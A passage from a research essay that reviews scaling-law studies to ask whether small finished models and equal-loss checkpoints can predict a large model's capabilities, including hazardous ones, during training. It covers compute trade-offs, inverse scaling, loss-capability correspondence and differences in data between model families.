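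Over-training widens the gap between the slopes because each extra token flattens the within-run slope and leaves the cross-size slope unchanged. The 8B Apertus model is far outside the range of DeepMind's data, but if the refitted law still held there, ten times the size would lower its loss by about 0.095 and ten times the tokens by 0.018. For the 70B Apertus model, the reductions would be 0.045 and 0.018.

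Gadre and colleagues tested whether the loss of over-trained models is predictable. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text collections and at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that the two exponents in the loss law are equal and rewrote it in terms of compute and the ratio M = D / N:

L = E + (p × M^h + q × M^−h) / C^h

Here h is half the shared exponent, and p and q are constants. If M stays fixed, the loss above the floor E falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute. Changing M moves the whole curve up or down but does not change that percentage. With an exponent close to the refitted ones, a model trained at 32 times the optimal ratio has about 20% more loss above the floor than an optimal model with the same compute. It would need about 2.7 times the compute to reach the same loss as the optimal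 model.

Using the rewritten law and five small models, one of them heavily over-trained, Gadre and colleagues predicted to within 0.7% the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as training the five small models combined.

This success does not support premise 1. Each curve in the study connects different models trained at the same ratio, whereas in a single run the size is fixed and the ratio rises with every step. A run therefore cuts across the curves instead of following one. A forecaster can still use the law to describe a run, but she has to enter size and tokens separately instead of using a trend in compute alone.

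Two other results from the study limit what we can learn from small models about an unfinished large one. Models trained on only five tokens per parameter did not fit the trend, and the early checkpoints of a large model have seen no more than that. Individual tests were much harder to predict than loss. For a 6.9B model, the predicted average error rate over 17 tests was within 3% of the true one on all three text collections, but on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the prediction was off by 26% to 82%.

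The exchange rate between size and tokens also depends on which models a researcher uses to estimate it. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens. They then estimated the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that size and tokens should grow at the same rate, and a higher one favours size. Besiroglu and colleagues had found 0.51. McLeish and colleagues got 0.70 when they fitted the same kind of law to all their checkpoints, and 0.75 when they used only checkpoints from after 120 billion tokens. With a different method, which finds the best model at each level of compute, using only those later checkpoints raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.80.

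A third method fits a curve through models of different sizes at each compute level. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) attributes this method's extrapolation errors to how researchers choose those sizes. The problems with these methods don't change the direction of the gap in heavily over-trained models, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

### Knowledge and code

Loss is an average, so the trade-off it shows between model size and training tokens may not apply to any one ability. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared answering factual questions with writing code. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute. Within a level, every model used about the same compute, so the larger ones trained on fewer tokens. They then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct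 answers in 19 datasets.

At a given level of compute, results plotted against model size form a U-shaped curve. Very small models have too few parameters, very large ones get too little training, and the lowest point marks the best size for the ability being tested. For factual questions, the best size was larger than the one Meta had found for general text when it planned its Llama 3 models. For code it was smaller, so code benefited more from extra tokens. Roberts and colleagues found this pattern in one set of datasets and confirmed it in another they had held back.

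The best model size for each ability determines which of its slopes is steeper when compute is divided in the way that is best for general text. At that division, the two slopes for general loss are equal. Factual knowledge would still improve if the developer moved some compute from tokens to size, so its cross-size slope must be steeper than its within-run slope. For code, the within-run slope must be steeper. Premise 1 therefore can't hold for both abilities at the same point, even if it holds exactly for the overall loss.

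The difference might have come from the training data, of which about 58% was rich in facts and 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues varied these shares, from 22% to 85% for factual text and from 11% to over 80% for code. Raising the share of relevant text increased the best model size for each ability, so the data mixture affects the exchange rate. But at equal shares, factual knowledge still needed more parameters than code. The best sizes matched only when the mixture contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text. The team suggests that facts are harder to compress because a model has to store each one, while code follows patterns that apply to many programs.

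Roberts and colleagues had the resources to run this second experiment only at the smallest level of compute, so the difference between the abilities might shrink or grow in larger models. They also acknowledge that code is a rough proxy for reasoning in general. The usual two-term law fitted individual abilities poorly, so they drew a separate curve for each level of compute instead. A forecaster therefore has no constants for knowledge or code to put into the slope formulas.

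### How a model picks up a fact

An experiment on single facts helps explain why knowledge depends so much on size. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that no model could already know about them. They took checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. They then resumed training on the original data with the invented passages added, some of them once and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps. They tested what the models had learned by measuring the probability of key phrases in 1,800 sentences. Some sentences repeated a passage word for word, others paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine several facts.

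Each time a model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the right phrase rose within a few dozen steps, and the gain then faded until the passage came up again. The model learned a fact when these gains built up faster than they faded.

The 7B model gained more from each encounter with a fact than the 1B model did. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. The team got the same result using the same constant learning rate at all three checkpoints, so the falling learning rate had not hidden an improvement. Chang and colleagues conclude that the benefits of size and of longer training are "qualitatively different". Longer runs help by giving the model more encounters with more facts.

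On this account, if a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses what it gained from one encounter before the next, the model will never learn it, however long the run continues with the same mixture of text. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between encounters that still allows learning. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curves, and note that the real threshold probably varies from fact to fact. Reducing the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the models forget faster and shortened the threshold, so the within-run slope for rare facts also depends on the training setup.

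The study shows that knowledge scores can rise across model sizes for different reasons than they rise during a single run, so the scores may not rise at the same rate in both cases. However, it compared only two sizes, the early 1B checkpoint learned erratically, and it did not measure how many more facts a model would know after ten times the tokens.

### Knowledge-heavy and skill-heavy hazards

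None of these studies tested dangerous capabilities, so what follows is inference. At equal compute, a checkpoint of a large model has more parameters than a finished smaller model and has trained on fewer tokens. If a hazard depends mainly on knowledge, such as the many technical facts behind a biological weapon, and knowledge depends more on size, the checkpoint may recall more of those facts than we would predict from the finished model's score. A developer who waited to test until training reached the compute at which finished models had become dangerous would then start too late.

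However, the checkpoint has been trained on fewer mentions of each rare fact than the finished model, and these may be too few for it to have learned the fact. Which effect is stronger could depend on how common the relevant facts are in the training text.

For a hazard that depends mainly on skill, such as writing working attack code, the error could go the other way. If coding depends more on tokens, the checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model at first and then gain more during the rest of its run. A reassuring result early in training would then be weak evidence about the hazard at the end of the run.

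These predictions apply to models near the compute-optimal point. Heavily over-trained small models have too few parameters for both knowledge and skill, so a larger model's checkpoint could be ahead of them in both. Most real hazards also involve both. A cyberattack, for example, requires knowledge of particular software and the ability to program.

### Abilities that decline during training

In the cases so far, increasing model size and training for longer both improved performance, differing only in how fast. On some tests, however, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) examines whether scores on such tests also fall as a single model trains.

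They gave 12 tests to all eight Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints, after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 300 billion tokens. Ten of the tests had won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The other two were versions of TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions.

For each test, they fitted a regression to the 64 scores:

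accuracy = b0 + bN n + bD d + bND n d + error

Here n and d are the logarithms of size and tokens, each rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The last product is an interaction, which lets the effect of tokens depend on size. The within-run slope for a model of size n is bD + bND n. If bND is negative, longer training helps larger models less, or harms them more. Premise 1 relies on a single exchange rate, but the rate then changes with size.

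The table gives t-values, which divide each estimated effect by its standard error. Values far from zero are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Test | Size | Tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 |
| Memo Trap | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 |
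| Hindsight Neglect | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Resisting Correction | +5.1 | +5.6 | −1.9 |

On the first five tests, larger models were less accurate. Accuracy also fell during training, and it fell faster in larger models. In Memo Trap, for example, the model must write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". As it learns the familiar saying better, it becomes more likely to end with "fonder". In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must end a repeating sequence with an unexpected symbol, and in Hindsight Neglect, it must judge whether a bet was wise when the outcome was misleading. From finished models alone, one could correctly infer that accuracy falls during training on all five tests, but not how the rate of decline depends on size.

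Resisting Correction is more troubling for a forecaster. It asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models did better overall, and so did models with more training. But the 12B model, which had been among the best at this test, got worse with further training. The interaction was negative but too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests), so the regression gave little sign of the decline. A forecaster who had only the overall trends would have expected the 12B model to keep improving.

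Results on the remaining tests were less clear. The two largest models seemed to decline on Redefine, which gives familiar symbols new meanings, and the 12B model seemed to decline on Repetitive Algebra. On NeQA, a test of negated questions, the interaction was positive, so training helped larger models more than smaller ones. Three other tests showed no clear pattern. The regression treats the 64 scores as independent, although each run contributed eight of them, so it probably overstates how certain the effects are. There was only one run per size, so the 12B model's decline could be peculiar to that run.

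Michaelov and Bergen chose these tests because earlier researchers had already found inverse scaling on them. The five clear declines out of 12 therefore can't be used to estimate how common declines are among ordinary abilities. The choice of tests may also explain why size and training had such similar effects. Michaelov and Bergen leave open whether other abilities decline during training but not with model size.

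A second set of runs provides a partial check. In *Inverse Scaling*, their report on the contest, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tested a series of Anthropic models, ranging from 2 million to 52 billion parameters, at 15 checkpoints up to 400 billion tokens. Michaelov and Bergen compared the two sets of results and found them broadly similar for models of similar size. Scores on Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression declined during training at every size. On Memo Trap, the large models' scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores tended to improve.

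The Anthropic models also declined on Resisting Correction, but only at the largest size. The 13B model's score did not fall, although Pythia's had already fallen at 12B. During training, the 52B model's accuracy fell, recovered, rose further and then fell again. A forecaster could not have used Pythia's decline to predict where that last fall would occur, and a few widely spaced checkpoints might have missed it.

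Later comparisons of finished models found further reversals. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) extended the contest's tests to models with up to 540 billion parameters. Scores still declined steadily on only four of the 11 tests, while on six they fell and then rose. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) compared 56 models and found opposite trends within a single test. As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both turned upwards.

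Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the smaller models had answered them, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Both studies also compare different models, so a decline that reverses in a larger model might not reverse if a developer trains the smaller one for longer. At 300 billion tokens, Pythia's smaller models were still improving on Resisting Correction, but the 12B model had already begun to decline.

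## Does equal loss mean equal capability?

A forecaster can avoid much of the trouble with matching models on compute by matching them on loss instead. Under the refitted loss law, a 160M model trained on 300 billion tokens has the same loss as a 1.4B model trained on about 8 billion. At equal compute, the 1.4B model would have trained on 34 billion tokens, and its loss would already be well below the 160M model's. Matching on loss picks the earlier 1.4B checkpoint, which is a fair comparison if models with equal loss have equal capabilities (premise 2).

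The strongest argument that equal loss means equal capability is that models of every size pass through the same states as their loss falls, and larger models reach each state in fewer tokens and go further. If so, a finished small model would closely resemble an early checkpoint of a large one.

Even if this is right, it covers only part of a large run. Suppose the best finished model available has 1.4B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the same law, a 12B model reaches that loss after about 32 billion tokens. For the other nine tenths of a 300-billion-token run, its loss is lower than any finished model's, so the forecaster has to extrapolate.

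### One curve for every size

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They used six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125M to 175B parameters, all trained on the same text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so models with equal perplexity also have equal loss. They tested checkpoints of each model on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in every prompt. The curves of average accuracy against perplexity largely overlapped across model sizes. The curves separated when accuracy was plotted against compute, and smaller models did better than larger ones at equal compute, except for the smallest. Premise 2 therefore held up better than premise 1 for these models, which shared the same training data.

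The resemblance extended to individual words. After the first tenth of its training, the 1.3B model got worse at predicting some words. Larger models also got worse at predicting those words, but later improved.

Xia and colleagues had to construct unusual text to find an exception to the pattern that models with equal perplexity behave alike. They subtracted the 30B model's next-word probabilities from the 125M model's and generated text from the difference. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. At first, the models got better at predicting it. The larger ones later began to assign it lower probability, but the 125M model did not. Loss on this text followed overall perplexity less closely, and the team concluded that models with equal perplexity are not entirely identical.

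In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets. On each dataset, the three models' scores fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These finished models largely shared a curve too, and their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter. The scatter matters here because the stand-in inference compares finished models with unfinished ones.

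On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it:

score = f(L) if L < η, otherwise 0

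Here η is the loss threshold, f(L) rises as the loss L falls, and a score of zero means the model does no better than guessing. By this definition, a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly gain the ability at the same loss. Researchers separately dispute whether the flat stretch depends on how the tests are scored.

Knowing the threshold η would be very useful to a developer, who could watch the loss approach it. But a forecaster can't find η from models whose losses are all still above it, because those models all score zero. Du and colleagues likewise say that extrapolating from models with higher loss will not predict every ability of models with lower loss.

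They also read scores and losses off the graphs in Meta's paper on the LLaMA models. Most points again fell on one trend. The exception was LLaMA-65B, which did worse during the first tenth of its training than smaller models with the same loss. The team suggests that smoothing in the graphs may have distorted the early points, but they couldn't check this without the checkpoints. The exception matters because forecasters want to know about early checkpoints of large models.

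### What moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, provide the strongest defence of premise 2. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they changed one feature of training at a time and looked at whether the relation between two losses changed. They described the relation with a formula that Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, had developed:

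L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text is a model's loss on general text, and L_test is its loss on the correct answers to a test. The two E terms are the lowest losses possible after training on a given text collection, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings had little or no effect on the curve. Even replacing the transformer, the standard architecture, with a very different one called Mamba moved it only slightly, but changing the training text moved it a lot. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform similarly on tests, however else they differ.

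This conclusion is about the probability a model gives the correct answer, which can rise without the model choosing that answer more often. On a set of hard science questions, one Mamba model's loss followed the curve closely while its accuracy never rose above chance. The formula also fitted some datasets poorly at high losses, where the points mostly come from early in training.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the relation the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They checked it on small models with two layer arrangements, and accuracy on several easy tests again followed one trend. They recommend repeating this check in each new project, because it takes far less compute than training the models.

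They also note that models with equal loss can be equally capable even when nobody can predict how capable they will be. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Models of every size could still share an irregular curve, so this finding does little to undermine comparisons at equal loss. It is a much bigger problem for forecasts that extend the curve past the best finished model.

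### Do models learn in the same order?

If models do pass through the same states, their behaviour should also change in the same sequence. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for such a sequence in 1,418 checkpoints from transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and from small models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to words in ordinary sentences, and tried to predict it from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in the training text, and how close its meaning is to the words before it.

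All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to reflect how common each word is. That influence then weakened as the preceding four words became more important, and finally the balance stabilized. At their best, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

The 98% is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it sounds. The fit peaked early in training, when the models did little more than predict common words, and later fell to as low as about 50% in the largest models. The largest Pythia models began to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during this last phase, when the simple quantities explained the larger models least well. The smaller models also still relied more on word frequency, so they did not end training in quite the same state as the larger ones.

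Liu and colleagues (2026) studied more recognisable skills in their work on what they call the implicit curriculum. For each of 91 tasks, they recorded the first checkpoint at which a model scored above 80%. Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, and learned multi-step arithmetic late. They compared the orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models (including Pythia 2.8B, which they added for this comparison) and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

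| Pair of models | Agreement in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Crystal 7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 12B | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M | 0.64 |

Models in the same family did not always agree closely. The 1B version of OLMo 2 agreed better with both Pythia models in the table than with the 13B version of OLMo 2. This is discouraging for the stand-in inference, which uses small models to describe much stronger ones. But part of the pattern may come from the method, because Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, and weak models have more of these tasks.

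The agreement also depends on what counts as learning a task. When the team used half of each model's own best score as the threshold, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was only 0.09. The team points out that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but the shared order is then the order in which models become competent at tasks, and their learning curves may have quite different shapes.

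Combined tasks, such as translating a word and then capitalising it, emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others the combined task emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter.

Knowing the order in which models learn skills isn't enough to predict when a model will learn each one. Liu and colleagues found that the timing varied between models. Michaelov and colleagues found that the phases generally came earlier in larger Pythia models, but later in the larger of two GPT-2 models. Neither team compared its models at equal loss, so their results support a common path but don't show that models with equal loss have reached the same point on it.

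Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, did use loss, though only in a toy problem. They trained four sizes of small transformer to predict several interleaved sequences of numbers, each marked with a label. When a label came up again, the model had to recall the right sequence and resume it. Continuing a sequence once its next item was visible began to work at a loss of slightly over 0.1. Producing that first item from the label alone came later, at about 0.065. (These losses are squared errors, so they can't be compared with losses on text.)

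Models of all four sizes made each transition at nearly the same loss, with one exception. In one version of the recall test, the smallest model started to succeed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a large gap on this scale. A forecaster who relied on the smallest model would have expected the ability too early in the larger ones.

The team found the same split between starting and continuing in OLMo 2 7B when it translated English words into Spanish from two examples. With the meaningless labels "X" and "Y", the model learned to produce the first token of the translation rather suddenly, at around step 50,000. Its success on the second token was higher and grew more gradually. The gap disappeared with the labels "English" and "Spanish", because the earlier checkpoints could already translate but couldn't infer the task from the examples alone. Even a simple test can therefore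 combine abilities that appear at different losses.

### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Several studies have found models with equal loss but different capabilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. Models also kept improving on those tasks after their loss stopped falling. The differences were clearest when the loss was near its minimum.

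Du and colleagues reply that this work concerns models fine-tuned for each task, and that large language models are usually far from their minimum loss. For small models, the second point is weaker now than it was in 2024, because heavy over-training brings them close to the lowest loss possible at their size.

More recent exceptions come from changes to the training recipe. Training text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and each source has its own ideal parameter values. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is much closer to all of these ideals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nexus* that the closer model should cope better with new tasks. They designed an optimiser that favours parameter changes that help with all the sources. In a 3B model, it left the training loss nearly unchanged but improved accuracy by 15% on grade-school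 mathematics problems, 8% on harder ones and 4% on a coding test.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that ordinary optimiser settings hardly matter, but this does not rule out an effect from an optimiser designed to have one. The model's shape can matter too. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on tests.

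*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies only weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly during training. Models with lower loss usually performed better on later tasks. In some groups, though, models with similar losses performed differently, or the model with the lower loss performed worse.

Roberts and colleagues provide indirect evidence against the idea that equal loss means equal capability. If every ability depended only on loss, the model with the lowest loss at a given level of compute would be best at everything. They found instead that the best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for code. Yet Du and colleagues found that scores on a test of factual knowledge followed loss almost perfectly across model sizes. These results can both be right if the differences in score between models with the same loss are small compared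 with the improvement as loss falls.

The exceptions differ in which model size does better at equal loss. In the 2022 study, larger models did better than expected from their loss, so a forecast based on loss would underestimate them. LLaMA-65B did worse than expected early in training, and results from toy recall models suggest that small models can also outperform larger ones at the same loss.

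### What the average hides

Forecasters can compare losses directly only if the models predict the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Researchers therefore often convert the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 2.4 with tokens that average five. The first model's loss is 0.72 bits per byte and the second's is 0.69, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Converting to bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer but not for differences in training data. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 therefore can't be applied to another developer's models.

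Average loss can also hide large changes in rare skills. If a model suddenly masters a skill that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.1, its average loss falls by only 0.00045. By the loss law, a 12B model at the end of a 300-billion-token run would get the same reduction from about 1% more training. A developer watching the loss would see nothing unusual, and two models with equal loss could easily differ on such a skill.

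Rare knowledge is a particular concern. If a fact appears once in every billion tokens, the finished 160M model in the opening example has been trained on it 300 times, and the 1.4B checkpoint with the same loss only about eight times. The larger model learns more from each exposure, but equal loss requires this to make up for having fewer exposures only on average, not for every fact.

The evidence for premise 2 comes mostly from tests of common language skills, multiple-choice questions and short problems. On these, a finished small model is a reasonable guide to a larger model's checkpoint with the same loss, if both used the same data and training recipe. The small model is weaker evidence about hazards that depend on rare technical knowledge. A developer could improve the comparison by measuring loss on text closer to the hazard, such as security research or laboratory protocols. Chen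 and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because their 3B model's advantage appeared as a loss 0.012 lower on text unlike its training data.

Agentic abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack over many steps, are even further from what these studies tested. An agent has to choose actions, notice its mistakes and recover from them, and it learns much of this in post-training. Two base models with the same loss might respond differently to post-training, and none of these studies post-trained models matched on loss and then tested them on long tasks.

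## Differences in data and architecture between models

Matching models on loss works best when they have the same data and training recipe. Public models from different developers rarely share either, so fitting a trend across them relies heavily on premise 3, that the models differ in nothing else that matters. Anyone who plots scores against size alone will attribute every other advantage of the larger models to size.

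### What varies along with size

| Difference | Example | Role in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | How strictly the developer filters web pages | Cohort effect |
| Data mixture | The share of code or scientific papers | Cohort effect between runs, period effect if it changes during a run |
| Architecture | Number of layers, form of attention | Cohort effect |
| Tokenizer | How text splits into tokens | Cohort effect that also changes the scale of the loss |
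| Post-training | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Cohort effect between finished models |
| Release date | 2023 or 2025 | A label for the cohort |

When a forecaster compares a finished assistant with a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, post-training is closer to a difference in how far along the two models are in training, because the checkpoint has not reached that stage yet.

A model's release date stands in for everything that changed between one generation and the next, and has no effect of its own. On a set of coding tests that Ettinger and colleagues assembled, OLMo 2 32B scored 20.5 and OLMo 3 32B scored 39.7, although the older model had trained on more tokens. The 7B version of OLMo 3 also beat the older 32B model, with 30.7. The team had used these tests to choose its training data, which may have inflated the newer models' scores. But on a coding test that the team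 did not run until after the release, OLMo 3 32B still scored higher than OLMo 2 32B, with 21.8 compared to 8.2.

### One line through two families

Suppose two developers each release two models, with these scores on the same test.

| Family | 1B | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 55 | – |

Family A gains 10 points per tenfold increase in size. Family B gains 10 points from a sevenfold increase, or about 12 per tenfold. But a single regression line through all four scores rises by only 2.7 points per tenfold, because the family with the better recipe has the smaller models. If family B kept gaining at its own rate, a 70B version would score about 67, while the single line predicts 50.

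The slope can even change sign. If family B's scores were 10 points higher, at 55 and 65, the single line would fall by 2.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, even though scores still rise with size in both families. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. When the slope shrinks but stays positive, the cause is the same but the effect is harder to notice.

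Real models can produce results close to those in the invented example. On Ettinger and colleagues' mathematics tests, OLMo 3 scored 54.7 at 7B and 61.9 at 32B, while Apertus scored 29.2 at 8B and 39.7 at 70B. Each family gains about 11 points per tenfold increase in size, but a single line fitted to all four scores rises only 3.7 points per tenfold increase.

When the larger model has the better recipe, the comparison instead overstates the gain from size. On the coding tests, scores within each generation of OLMo rise by about 14 or 15 points per tenfold increase in size. A forecaster who had only the 7B model from OLMo 2 (10.4) and the 32B model from OLMo 3 (39.7) would calculate a rise of 44 points per tenfold increase.

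A regression that fits a separate intercept for each family and one shared slope avoids both errors, much as the between-within regression does for people of different ages. For the four invented scores, the slope is about 11. That slope still compares models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how fast any of them improved during training. A developer trying out a new recipe also can't use the regression to estimate the new family's intercept, because the family has no finished models yet.

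### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a scaling law that uses many model families at once without assuming that they share a training recipe. They call it observational because it relies on existing models.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (Ruan et al., 2024) compares 77 base models from 21 families using their scores on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and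 coding, and the third mainly programming. Together they explained about 97%, so three numbers can replace a model's eight scores with little loss.

The next step relates these numbers to compute, separately for each family:

S_m = θ_f × log C_m + ν_f

S_m is the set of capability scores for model m, and C_m is its training compute. θ_f is the rate at which capability rises with compute in family f, and ν_f is the family's starting level. On the first component, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 0.52 for Llama-2, 0.43 for Qwen1.5, 0.17 for Pythia and 0.13 for OPT.

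The last step predicts a harder task from the capability numbers:

E_m = σ(β × S_m + α)

E_m is the model's error rate on the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants α and β have no subscript f, so they are the same for every family. A family's recipe can affect performance on the harder task only through the capability numbers.

The equations also convert one family's compute into another's. If x is the number of powers of ten above 10²¹ operations, the fitted lines for the first component are 0.52x − 0.92 for Llama-2 and 0.43x − 0.52 for Qwen1.5. A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ operations (x = 2) therefore scores 0.34. A Llama-2 model would need x = 2.42 to match it, which is about 2.6 times the compute. At 10²⁴ operations the ratio falls to 1.8, so no single multiplier converts between the two families. The converted figure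 is a form of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

With this approach, Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent. They needed only GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, not its training compute. They also predicted several abilities that seem to appear suddenly, using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B.

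The method corrects for differences between families in both height and slope, but it assumes that two models with the same capability numbers will do equally well on the harder task, even if they come from different families. That is plausible for tasks that draw on general reasoning but doubtful for a hazardous capability that depends on narrow knowledge, because one developer may have removed that knowledge from the training text while another left it in.

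The family slopes are also rough estimates. Llama-2's line fits perfectly, but it runs through only three models. The families with the flattest slopes are among the weakest, so their slopes may be flat partly because they score close to chance. The slopes also come from finished models, so they describe training no better than other cross-model trends do.

### Experiments that change one thing at a time

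Researchers who train their own models can hold most of the training setup fixed and measure the effect of a single difference, such as the model's shape. Two transformers with the same number of parameters can differ in depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Most published models keep a similar ratio between depth and width.

In the Gemstones suite, McLeish and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth. At each of five sizes, they trained three to five models of different shapes, with parameter counts within 5% of the target. Depth ranged from 3 to 80 layers across the suite. For the same number of operations, deeper models reached a lower loss and made fewer errors on benchmarks, but they took much longer to train with common open-source software. A trend across model sizes or amounts of compute can therefore partly reflect differences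 in shape. The usual 6ND rule was too inaccurate for the extreme shapes, so the team used its own formula to count operations.

The Gemstones paper tested how much the choice of models affects a fitted trend. It fitted the loss law to five Gemstones models and five DeepMind models of similar size and shape, with matched token counts. With only these models, the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute fell from 0.70 to 0.63 in the Gemstones data and rose from 0.51 to 0.61 in DeepMind's. Both sets came from controlled experiments, whereas a forecaster who collects public models has far less choice of sizes and shapes.

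DataDecide provides the broadest test of differences in data. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model size on each of 25 text collections to test whether the best collection for small models is also the best for larger ones. They ranked the collections by the scores of 150M models, each of which takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B model. For about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections, the one that did better at 150M also did better at 1B. The order was reversed for the other 60 or so.

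If better data raised the whole curve by a fixed amount, every pair would keep its order at every size, apart from noise. The 80% figure suggests that much of the effect of data works this way, and fitting a separate height for each family would correct for that part. But the trends for different collections often crossed, and the team found it hard to tell true crossings from noise in the scores. Fitting a trend to several sizes for each collection should in principle have caught the crossings, but none of the eight methods they tried identified the better collection more accurately than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute.

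The reliability of the ranking also depended on the test. Small models ranked the collections well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but a reliable ranking on HellaSwag required much more compute. All of these results come from models with 1B parameters or fewer.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

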